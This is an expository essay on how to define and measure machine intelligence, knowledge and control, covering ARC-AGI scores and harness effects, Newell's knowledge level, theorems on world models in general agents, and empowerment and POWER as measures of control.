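Luuk keeps knowledge out of the score by comparing only systems that have the same amount of it. His *epistemic intelligence* is a relation between two systems in one domain, with the same accessible knowledge and the same computing budget. For each task, each system proposes a fixed number of hypotheses, best guess first, and an agreed test accepts or rejects each one. Higher ranks carry at least as much weight as lower ones, and the score is

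(total weight of the ranks whose hypotheses pass) / (total weight of all ranks)

Suppose two mechanics listen to a bicycle that clicks. Each ranks three possible faults, more than one of which may be real, and the ranks have weights 3, 2 and 1. The first mechanic's first and third guesses are correct, so she scores (3 + 1)/6 = 4/6. The second mechanic's second and third guesses are correct, which scores (2 + 1)/6 = 3/6. Both found two faults, but the first mechanic put a correct guess at the top, which saves time when tests are slow. One task is not enough to compare their intelligence. The more intelligent system is the one with the higher average score over many tasks drawn from an agreed distribution.

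The weights strongly affect the score. With equal weights the mechanics tie at 2/3, and with weights of 3, 2 and 1 a pass at the top counts as much as two passes lower down. For each hypothesis, the score also counts only whether it passes. Unless the test excludes them, a system could do very well with safe but useless proposals ("something on this bicycle is making a noise") or with three versions of one good idea. The agreed test therefore has to require informative and distinct hypotheses, and designing it involves much of the judgment about what counts as intelligent.

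A system can score highly under this definition without learning anything, because the definition covers only the proposals the system makes from what it already has. Chollet's formula measures the acquisition of skill, so the same system would score much lower on it.

### Whether recombining old models counts

In *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, Kralisch centers his account of intelligence on learning. He describes cognition as translating observations into actions, which can happen on three levels. On level 1, the agent has a stored response for each observation. On level 2, it computes a response using models of its environment and possibly its memories and current preferences. Level 3 is any process that improves the models or level 3 itself. Kralisch calls level 2 understanding and level 3 intelligence, though he acknowledges that some readers may prefer "crystallized" and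 "fluid" intelligence, psychology's terms for using acquired knowledge and for reasoning about new problems.

On this view, intelligence contributes to competence only indirectly. If an agent's models already fit its environment and nothing unusual happens, more intelligence makes no difference to what it achieves. But it needs intelligence to adjust its models if, for example, one of its eyes goes blind. An observer can therefore infer level 3 ability only by putting the agent in new circumstances.

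But new circumstances may not be enough. A commenter under the post imagined a hunter-gatherer who wants fruit from a tree too thorny to climb and works out that he can break a long branch off another tree and knock the fruit down. The commenter suggested that people most often mean this kind of problem-solving when they talk about intelligence, so it belongs on level 3. Kralisch disagreed, because the man may already have models of branches, reach and loose fruit, and can combine them into a new plan without changing any of them. That would be level 2, even though the problem is new to him and most onlookers would call him intelligent.

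Luuk's score would count the hunter-gatherer's plan whether or not his models change. Chollet's framework would probably count it too, because Chollet's examples of intelligent systems include a procedure that assembles a new program from old parts, though the old parts are priors. It seems odd to deny intelligence to someone who solves a new problem just because he already understood all its pieces. Kralisch has a point, though, since success at one new problem doesn't show that an agent could learn something its models lack. He conceded that he should perhaps avoid the word "intelligence" for level 3, but hadn't found a better one.

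The boundary is unclear in any case. Another commenter asked about how many moves ahead a player can look in chess or Go. Kralisch thought that learning to divide thinking time between breadth and depth belonged on level 3, then wondered whether some of it belonged on a fourth level, where a system improves its own ways of learning.

### ARC-AGI: an attempt to measure efficiency

Along with his formula, Chollet proposed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid.

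The tests hold constant, as far as possible, the knowledge that a task requires. According to the developmental theory of *core knowledge*, people seem to be born with certain assumptions: that objects persist and don't pass through one another, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be added and compared, and that shapes have insides, outsides and distances between them. Chollet wanted tasks to require these assumptions and nothing learned, so the grids contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats. The scores count solved tasks instead of applying his formula, and they reflect efficiency only because a solver gets so few examples.

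In 2025, the foundation that now runs the tests added harder grids (ARC-AGI-2), which take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals. The third version, described in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), switches to small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a click, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then carry out a plan.

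Here the score depends directly on efficiency. If a good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine earns (*h*/*a*)² for it, with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight, because a player can sometimes pass the first by luck. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a machine can compute for any length of time between them without lowering its score. In its earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI, but the score allows only a narrower comparison, of the number of moves each needs.

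The foundation tested 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at candidate games, with a median time of 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule, and the testing did not show that a typical person can solve them all. The human figure *h* comes from the upper-median player among those who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. Participants received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, or roughly $13 to $21 a game.

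When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup, for $26,098, and 99.9% in another, for $18,817. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The set has 55 games, so the better result cost about $340 a game, many times what the foundation paid people. In the first setup, using medium instead of higher reasoning effort lowered the score to 38.6%. It also raised the cost to $48,090, because the model made more moves and each move needed another call to it.

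The two setups differ in the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and its actions to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. The gap has persisted in newer models, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports:

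| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so these grid puzzles can measure little further improvement among the top systems.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness and also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Some harnesses do supply skill at particular games. Researchers who knew a few of the public games built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. But an adapter that preserves a model's own reasoning supplies no strategy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our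 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, who also remember their reasoning between moves, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models.

### Whether anyone can hold knowledge equal

Chollet's formula requires a value for a system's prior knowledge, and Luuk's comparison requires two systems with the same knowledge. Nobody can list the knowledge in a large pretrained model. Its training data may contain trillions of words, and the data would not show what knowledge the model has, because a model does not retain everything in its training data.

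A model's reasoning can reveal that it already knows a benchmark. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained grids of bare numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the coding ARC uses. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data included plenty of ARC material. Developers can also prepare a model without access to the secret test tasks, by having it generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, the model may have practised most of what a new test puzzle requires. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not.

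For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. This makes practice less useful, but it doesn't show how much practice a model has had on similar games. The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months is a very large gain in competence at unfamiliar games. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of it came from better reasoning, better memory between moves or practice on similar games. The human players also had years of experience with screens and buttons, and most had presumably played a video game before.

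Testing a system that starts with almost no knowledge avoids the problem. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only ARC's own puzzles with the test answers hidden. The network's prior knowledge is almost fully known, except for what Vakde built into the architecture. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 does far better on both but starts with vastly more knowledge, and nobody can calculate which of the two makes better use of its knowledge.

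Narrower comparisons can hold knowledge equal. Two search procedures that run on the same trained model start with the same knowledge, and so do two architectures trained on the same data, if neither design has answers built in. Astra's scores at maximum effort, 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other, come from the same model, so knowledge in its weights can't explain the difference. Luuk's definition works well for cases like these, but badly for ranking models from different companies against each other or against a person.

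Even a complete list of what a system knows wouldn't specify when it is supposed to learn. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for what he can do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems, and people would still call him intelligent. The two abilities normally go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that doesn't learn from its users.

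Drexler's separation applies clearly to a fixed program that plays one game, but less clearly to a language model, which can learn during use while its weights stay the same. Kralisch credits a model with a limited level 3 ability if it writes text for itself to read later, because this changes its future behavior. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that learns this way. Its agents try short runs of actions in an ARC-AGI-3 game and record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that they consult later. No weights change in response to the test games. The best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card.

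In Chollet's terms, such a model is a skill program relative to its training and an intelligent system relative to a new game. If the training procedure is the system under test, everything the model read counts as experience, and reaching its present skill took an enormous amount of it. If the trained model is the system under test, what it read counts as prior knowledge, and its experience of the game may be only a few dozen moves. The formula counts this knowledge against the system in either case, but counting moves, as ARC-AGI-3 does, leaves out almost all of it.

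## Knowledge an agent can already use

Comparing the intelligence of two agents with equal knowledge requires an account of what it means for an agent to know something. In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1980) inferred an agent's knowledge from what it does. Luuk instead counts the tested propositions that the agent can read. The two accounts differ on some important cases, such as whether a mathematician already knows a theorem she could prove but hasn't.

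### Inferring knowledge from behavior

Newell defined an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer has to credit it with to predict its actions. The observer also credits the agent with certain goals, and predicts its actions from a *principle of rationality*: an agent that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals will choose that action. Newell based this definition on an everyday inference. When a courier in a hurry turns off the main road into an alley, a colleague who sees her concludes that she knows the alley leads through.

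The definition leaves out how the agent stores its knowledge, because in Newell's view no finite store could contain it all. A chess player looking at a position can tell whether the queen could take a pawn now, or next move, or if the bishop moved first, and so on without end. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would have to be infinite. The player must therefore work out the entries she needs from something much smaller, and her knowledge is everything she could work out from it.

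It follows that anyone who knows a set of axioms knows every theorem they imply. This is false of people, and Newell called his account an approximation. It reliably predicts that a man can find the bedroom in his own house, but not whether he remembers a telephone number he has just looked up. It also can't determine what an agent with conflicting goals will do. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a rival who would marry her lover. She signals a door to him, but we couldn't predict which one from a complete list of what she knows.

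*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) later based a definition of intelligence on the gap between what an agent could work out and what it actually uses. Under this definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it behaves like an ideal agent with the same knowledge and goals but unlimited memory and processing. The paper treats generality separately, as the range of goals, knowledge and interactions that the system can handle. A program that sorts lists perfectly would therefore be perfectly intelligent over a tiny range, whereas Pei Wang's definition gives it no intelligence.

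This definition compares each agent with its own ideal, so nobody needs to find two agents with equal knowledge. But it can become circular. An observer who infers knowledge only from actions can blame every failure on ignorance and never find any lack of intelligence. He can also explain a failure by assuming a different goal; the courier, for example, may have gone into the alley to smoke. He needs separate evidence of what the agent knows, such as its answers to direct questions. The tests in which language models described a situation correctly and then chose the wrong action provided such evidence, so under the 1989 definition those errors count against the models' intelligence.

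### Facts, access and know-how

For Luuk, a *hypothesis* is a proposition about the world with a fixed scope, such as one population or one type of cell. A *fact* is a hypothesis that has passed an agreed test, so an untested hypothesis isn't a fact even if it is true. Passing is provisional, and a false hypothesis can count as a fact until some test rejects it. *Knowledge* is a set of facts.

A system's *accessible knowledge* is the set of relevant propositions it can reach without running experiments and without taking actions that expand its permissions. The second condition decides most of the borderline cases:

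| Case | Accessible at the start? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page the system may already open | Yes | Nothing |
| Reading a page behind a login it lacks | No | Its control: with the login, the page becomes accessible |
| Taking a new measurement | No | It must run the experiment, and the result then becomes knowledge |
| Extracting a secret by hacking or coercion | No | Its control, which then enlarges its knowledge |

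Whether a web search counts as knowledge thus depends on the system's permissions, which an administrator can change. This is convenient for anyone deciding what a system should be allowed to read, but it fits less well with the definition of a fact, because many propositions on the web have passed no test. On a literal reading, the relevant ones are accessible knowledge too.

Luuk also uses a knowledge score, K. In an appendix, he lets K include whatever the system can retrieve or extract, so a skilled hacker could have little accessible knowledge but a high K. The maximum score of 1 means the agent knows enough to make full use of the control it has. An agent that can only press a single button may need very little knowledge to score 1. If it is then given a complicated new machine, its K can fall even though it has forgotten nothing.

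A more serious gap is that Luuk's formal definition covers only propositions, although he relies on recipes, checklists and standard procedures as a source of competence. Some procedures convert easily into propositions. "These steps produce bread" is one, and baking a loaf tests it. A practised cyclist's balance is much harder to write down as a list of tested statements. Rosenbloom and colleagues distinguish *declarative* knowledge, of what is true in the world, from *procedural* knowledge, of which actions are possible, when to take them and how to carry them out. They add *episodic* knowledge, of what has happened in the agent's own past. Soar, the general problem-solving program they were building, handled procedural knowledge well, but its single method of learning left significant questions about how it could acquire and use the other two kinds. An account of competence needs to cover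 at least facts and procedures.

### What Archimedes lacked

Luuk's main argument that intelligence can't replace missing knowledge concerns Archimedes, who approximated π, found the law of the lever and came close to integral calculus in the third century BCE. Luuk thinks it absurd to say that Archimedes failed to discover relativity or prove Fermat's Last Theorem because he wasn't clever enough. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, a long record of planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley experiment, whose results prompted special relativity. Using illustrative numbers, Luuk puts Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950 on a path from prehistoric knowledge to the discovery of relativity at step 1,000. Nobody could cover the missing steps in one lifetime. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent system couldn't deduce quantum field theory from classical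 mechanics without experimental evidence.

The argument conflates two kinds of missing knowledge. Archimedes could not have worked out the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment by thought alone. But algebra, calculus and everything else that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem requires are products of thought, so he lacked only the time or speed to develop them. The example therefore supports a firm limit on what thought alone can discover about the physical world. For mathematics, it supports only the much weaker claim that the work takes more steps than a person can complete in a lifetime.

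Recent mathematics supports this. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, and neither needed a new observation of the physical world. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checkers had passed every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

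On Newell's account, mathematicians had known the Riemann hypothesis all along, since it follows from axioms they already accepted, but they lacked the ability to derive it from them. For Luuk, it became a fact when it passed the agreed test. Luuk's usage is closer to ordinary speech, but Newell's makes it clearer that what was missing was reasoning.

Lean checks whether each step of the proof follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Alpöge and Claude could draw on more than a century and a half of mathematics that Riemann never saw, so the proof doesn't show that prerequisites are unimportant. A stricter test would give a system only the mathematics of 1859. Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, imagines a more extreme case, a "naive genius" that reasons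 far better than any person but knows only what people knew in the year 600. Given long enough, it could presumably rebuild much of modern mathematics, but it couldn't work out the structure of DNA without X-ray images.

Luuk expects the objection that a superintelligence could reason its way to new knowledge. Bostrom has pressed a version of this objection, that such a system might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that in science a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Luuk accepts mathematics as an exception, but points out that searching for a proof takes time and that a theorem gives nobody power over the physical world until someone builds something with it.

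The part about the Higgs boson is weaker than it looks, because it partly follows from Luuk's definition of knowledge. An agent can act successfully on a belief that nobody has tested. If the courier reasons correctly that the side gate must be open, she gets in, whether or not her belief counted as a fact when she set out. Agents score well on his own measure, epistemic intelligence, when their untested guesses usually turn out right, and such agents should need fewer tests before acting. How far this gets them depends on the consequences of a mistake, which are minor when trying a gate but severe when building a factory around a chemical reaction that doesn't happen.

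### Knowledge that saves thinking

Knowledge can also substitute for intelligence, a familiar idea that is much less controversial than the reverse. Following a recipe takes less intelligence than inventing one, and people of ordinary ability now routinely solve problems that Archimedes could not solve. A lookup table is the extreme case, since its user only has to find the right row.

Tables get large very quickly, though. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries. A schoolchild can get the same answers from the hundred products of single digits and a short procedure for carrying, but has to think a little each time. Most useful knowledge is probably of this mixed sort. It reduces the thinking needed without eliminating it, and it covers cases that nobody has listed.

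Cotton-Barratt describes how thinking produces such knowledge, using two terms from psychology that he adapts to machines. A system's *crystallized intelligence* is how well it performs with very little thought, for example in one pass through a neural network. Its *fluid intelligence* is how much better it performs when it uses its full capacity for thought, meaning its computing power and the algorithms that direct it.

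AlphaGo shows how knowledge and search can improve each other. Its developers first trained its networks on expert human games, so that it could suggest reasonable moves at once. A search procedure then used these suggestions to explore possible continuations, which led to better moves than the networks proposed on their own. AlphaGo played against itself in this way, and its developers trained the networks on the results. The networks could then immediately suggest moves that had previously required a search, which made the next round of searching more effective. AlphaZero, its successor, repeated this process without human games, starting only from the rules.

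Soar had done something similar with explicit rules in the 1980s. When its rules didn't settle which of two actions to take, it set a subgoal of working out which was better. It then summarized its reasoning in a new rule, which it could apply directly when the situation came up again. People can read Soar's rules, but AlphaZero's concepts exist only in the weights of its network. Those concepts account for much of AlphaZero's skill, yet they fit Luuk's definition of knowledge as a set of facts very badly.

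The loop also makes Cotton-Barratt's two quantities hard to interpret separately. Suppose a program wins 50% of its games without search and 80% with it, so its fluid intelligence is 30 percentage points. After retraining, it wins 75% without search and 90% with it. Its fluid intelligence has halved on this measure, though its search procedure hasn't changed and it plays better in both conditions. The difference between the two win rates shows how much search adds to what the program already knows, which helps in deciding how much computing power to use on each move, but it doesn't measure reasoning with knowledge held equal.

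In March 2025, Cotton-Barratt thought that language models could not yet produce knowledge of much value by the standards of human civilization, because they lacked clear feedback and the range of things they might try was too broad. That is no longer true in mathematics, where a proof checker gives feedback as clear as the result of a game of Go. In subjects without such a check, a system must get feedback from the world. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the essay, argued that this makes experiments central to the loop, and that an agent that seeks out informative situations learns far more for the same effort than one that only acts and watches.

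Cotton-Barratt expects stored knowledge to remain important even for superintelligent systems, because working everything out from scratch wastes computing power. He thinks the first such systems would almost certainly not be superintelligent if they had to do that.

### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, a generally competent agent must have learned a model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had thought that an agent that reacts well to whatever it sees doesn't need to carry a description of the world, because the world is its own best model.

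The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes, and a *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent never acts at random. It counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, its chance must be at least 90% of the best possible.

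Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. Imagine a robot in front of a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. To meet its goal, the robot must either raise its left arm and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then have it open more than *k* times. If *k* is 6, the right arm is the better choice, because the door has about a 65% chance of opening more than six times. If *k* is 7, the left arm is better, because the door has about a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. A perfect robot therefore switches arms between 6 and 7, and anyone who sees this can conclude, without looking inside the robot, that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes.

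For a true probability *p*, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

With *p* = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, this comes to about 0.06. An agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect one (δ = 0.9) guarantees the same accuracy if it performs at that level at a depth of 901. With very long goals, one option is usually so much likelier to succeed than the other that an agent choosing the wrong one would fail to meet even this low standard.

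The proof closely matches Newell's account, in which an observer infers an agent's knowledge from its goals and choices. Here the experimenter sets the goals, so the observer knows what they are. Because the agent succeeds, the observer learns what the environment is actually like as well as what the agent takes it to be. An agent's general competence, in this sense, therefore can't exceed what its knowledge of the environment allows, however it acquired that knowledge. The agent could in principle store the knowledge as a table of reactions, but the table would contain the same information as the model.

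The result doesn't hold for agents that aim only at the next state. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can do its task perfectly without its choices giving any information about the probabilities. A competent agent can also misjudge how likely rare events are. For *p* = 0.01, with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

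The assumption of competence at *every* goal is a strong one. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no imperfect agent that chooses from the current state alone can keep to a fixed δ however long the goals become. Small shortfalls can add up. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of a hundred subgoals has only 37% of the best chance of completing all of them. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, and show that good performance on goals that depend on a single transition guarantees an accurate estimate of that transition. This seems closer to how real agents work. An agent that buys things online has to understand the login page, and can be quite wrong about pages it never needs. (Their procedure has to be given the true probability before it can certify the agent's estimate, so it suits a tester who already knows the environment.)

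The models seem to be recoverable even when the assumption fails. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a simulated robot arm trained on only four target positions and without an explicit model. Larger networks tended to control the arm better and to contain more accurate models of it. A policy trained inside the extracted model could also handle targets that the original agent had never trained on. These results are correlations in small environments, but they are consistent with the theorem.

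*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that sometimes act at random and to agents that can't see the true state. The second extension is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it covers an agent to which every state looks the same. After its first move, such an agent can do no better than wander at random. Because there is no time limit, it can continue until the required events happen, and it may reach its goal without noticing. It still has to know the probabilities to make that first move well. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. A time limit might also make the result false.

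None of these proofs shows that an agent uses its model to plan. They also don't show that an agent with an accurate model will be competent, since it may plan badly. The proofs assume that the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by two of the team to conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in a fixed one, because it must also know what causes what.

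## Control: the actions open to an agent

An accurate model of the world is of little use to an agent that can't act on it. A prisoner may know exactly which key opens his cell and where the guard keeps it. What he lacks is *control*, which Luuk defines as the set of actions an agent can execute under its current permissions, available tools, physical access and institutional authorizations:

C = {*a* in A : *a* is permitted and the agent can execute *a*}

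Here A is the set of all actions. An administrator enlarges a program's control, C, by giving the program write access to a database, and shrinks C by revoking that access.

### Permission, ability and authority

Agents can often do things that they aren't permitted to do. The courier could climb the fence behind the customer's house, but she has no right to. Read literally, Luuk's definition doesn't count the climb as part of her control, although she could deliver the parcel that way. His treatment of hacking raises the same problem. On his account, a program that hacks into a server gains control, but it must already have been able to carry out the hack, which nobody had permitted.

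The literal reading suits someone who writes access rules, since the set of actions then matches what the rules allow. To measure competence, it seems better to count every action the agent can carry out, and to consider permissions only as far as something enforces them. Unlike a locked gate, which stops everyone without a key, a "no entry" sign stops only people who obey signs.

Some actions exist only because other people recognize them. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a police officer's authority to make arrests. A bystander can hold a thief by the arm just as an officer does, but only the officer is making an arrest, because courts and colleagues treat it as one. If they stop doing so, the officer can no longer make arrests, even though her body and equipment are unchanged. Sifakis groups authority with resources and skills as an agent's "faculties".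 An agent that lacks them may know what needs doing but be unable to do it. These faculties are broader than Luuk's control because they also include the ability to reason and social skills such as negotiation.

Sifakis also distinguishes the actions an agent chooses from those that come from its environment. A chess player controls her own moves but not her opponent's. The same set of actions can therefore be far more useful against one opponent than against another.

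### Rulers who inherited their power

Luuk argues from political history that control can matter more than intelligence. Leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have caused enormous harm, or forced through sweeping changes, with little understanding of economics, public health or engineering. They could do so because they controlled budgets, officials, infrastructure and the means of coercion. Luuk names no rulers and compares no cases, so the argument relies on the reader's knowledge of history, but the basic claim is hard to dispute. Inheritance strengthens the example because an heir gains control whatever his abilities, whereas scheming one's way to a throne takes some intelligence.

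However, a ruler can have an enormous effect without achieving his goal. One who orders farmers to double the harvest, and causes a famine, has changed millions of lives but failed to do what he intended. The history therefore supports a claim about impact, Luuk's word for what his formula breaks down, much better than a claim about competence. Impact and competence are similar only when the goal is crude, such as destroying a rebellious city.

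The ruler can also draw on other people's minds. He can order a canal without knowing how to build one because his engineers know. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) argues more generally that the disposition to perform tasks successfully belongs to a system made up of an agent and its context, which may include other agents, language and technology. This seems right as an account of competence, since a ruler whose officials all resign can do very little. But it doesn't show what the ruler himself contributes. To work that out, we have to treat him alone as the agent and count the civil service among his means of action, as Luuk does.

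### Empowerment: counting distinguishable results

Luuk scores control from 0 to 1, but his definition gives no way to calculate the score from a set of actions. Counting the actions is not adequate. Suppose a clerk at a dam can choose any of 5,000 colors for the letterhead, while an engineer can only close the floodgate. The clerk has far less control over anything that matters, despite having 5,000 times as many actions.

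The number of actions open to an agent also depends on how finely we divide them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), consider a reader who can turn a page with either hand. Turning it with the left hand and turning it with the right are two actions if we distinguish them by what she feels while turning it, but one if we distinguish them only by which page is open afterwards.

Their solution is to count results that the agent can tell apart. They treat the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the signal that arrives. The *mutual information* between the two is the number of bits that the reading gives, on average, about which actions the agent took. This depends on how often the agent chooses each action, so they take the maximum over all possible choice probabilities. In information theory, this maximum is the *capacity* of a channel, and they call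 it the agent's *empowerment*:

empowerment = the maximum, over all p(*a*), of I(*A*; *S*)

where *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is the sensor reading *n* steps later, p(*a*) is the probability of choosing each sequence and I is the mutual information. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero.

When there is no randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, places an agent on an open grid, where it can stay put or move to one of four neighboring squares. If its sensor shows its position, it has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of empowerment over one step. In a corner it can reach only three squares, which gives about 1.58 bits. Over two steps in the open, it has 25 possible sequences of actions but can reach only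 13 squares, because different sequences can end on the same square. For example, moving left and then right has the same result as staying put. Over five steps, 3,125 sequences lead to only 61 squares, or 5.93 bits.

Unreliable actions lower empowerment. A person with two buttons that light two different lamps has 1 bit of empowerment if both always work. If one press in ten lights the wrong lamp, she has only 0.53 bits, because she can no longer tell with certainty from the lit lamp which button she pressed. If half of the presses light the wrong lamp, she has no empowerment.

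Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. An immovable box blocks some squares, which slightly lowers the empowerment of an agent near it, to as little as 5.86 bits over five steps. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can choose where the box ends up as well as where it stands. This increase occurs only if the agent's sensor shows the box. An agent that can push the box but not perceive it has 5.93 bits, the same as with no box.

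So empowerment measures control that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted a quantity that could guide an animal's behavior from the animal's own point of view and apply equally to a bacterium near sugar and a person with money in the bank. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is generally better to be prepared. But empowerment leaves out effects that the agent never learns about. For example, a letter to a stranger may change his life even if he doesn't reply. One can include such effects by measuring the channel from actions to the state of the environment instead of to the agent's sensors.

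Another weakness is that empowerment treats each time separately. Suppose a traveler has lunch in one of two towns and spends the night in one of two cities. If her choice of town also settles the city, she still has two possible locations at noon and two at night, so her empowerment is 1 bit at each time. It is also 1 bit at each time if she can choose the town and the city separately, even though she has more control. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, raise this objection with a similar example. They also describe an environment in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it has no long-run value. Counting whole routes instead of final positions distinguishes the traveler's two cases, because she has two possible routes in the first and four in the second.

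Empowerment counts every distinguishable result equally, whether or not anybody could want it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where a robot decides which of two interfaces will respond to a person. She has three steps and one of four possible goals. The first interface is a board of seven switches. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but none of them reaches any of the goals. The second interface freezes the switches but lets her reach any of the four goals. It allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, because she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or never reach any. A robot that tried to maximize her empowerment would therefore give her the switches, even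 though they can't help her reach her goal.

The switchboard example is a mathematical version of the clerk's letterhead. To check whether the problem arises only in contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, where every outcome was a possible goal. The average rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on the chance of attaining each goal was 0.58. Empowerment can therefore be a very poor guide to useful control when many of the options are worthless, and it is only a rough guide even when none are.

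### POWER: the value of the best option

Turner and colleagues start from goals instead. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and represent each goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. Their measure, which they write POWER, is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions *R*, of [V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

V*(*s*, *R*) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect from state *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ per round. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per round.

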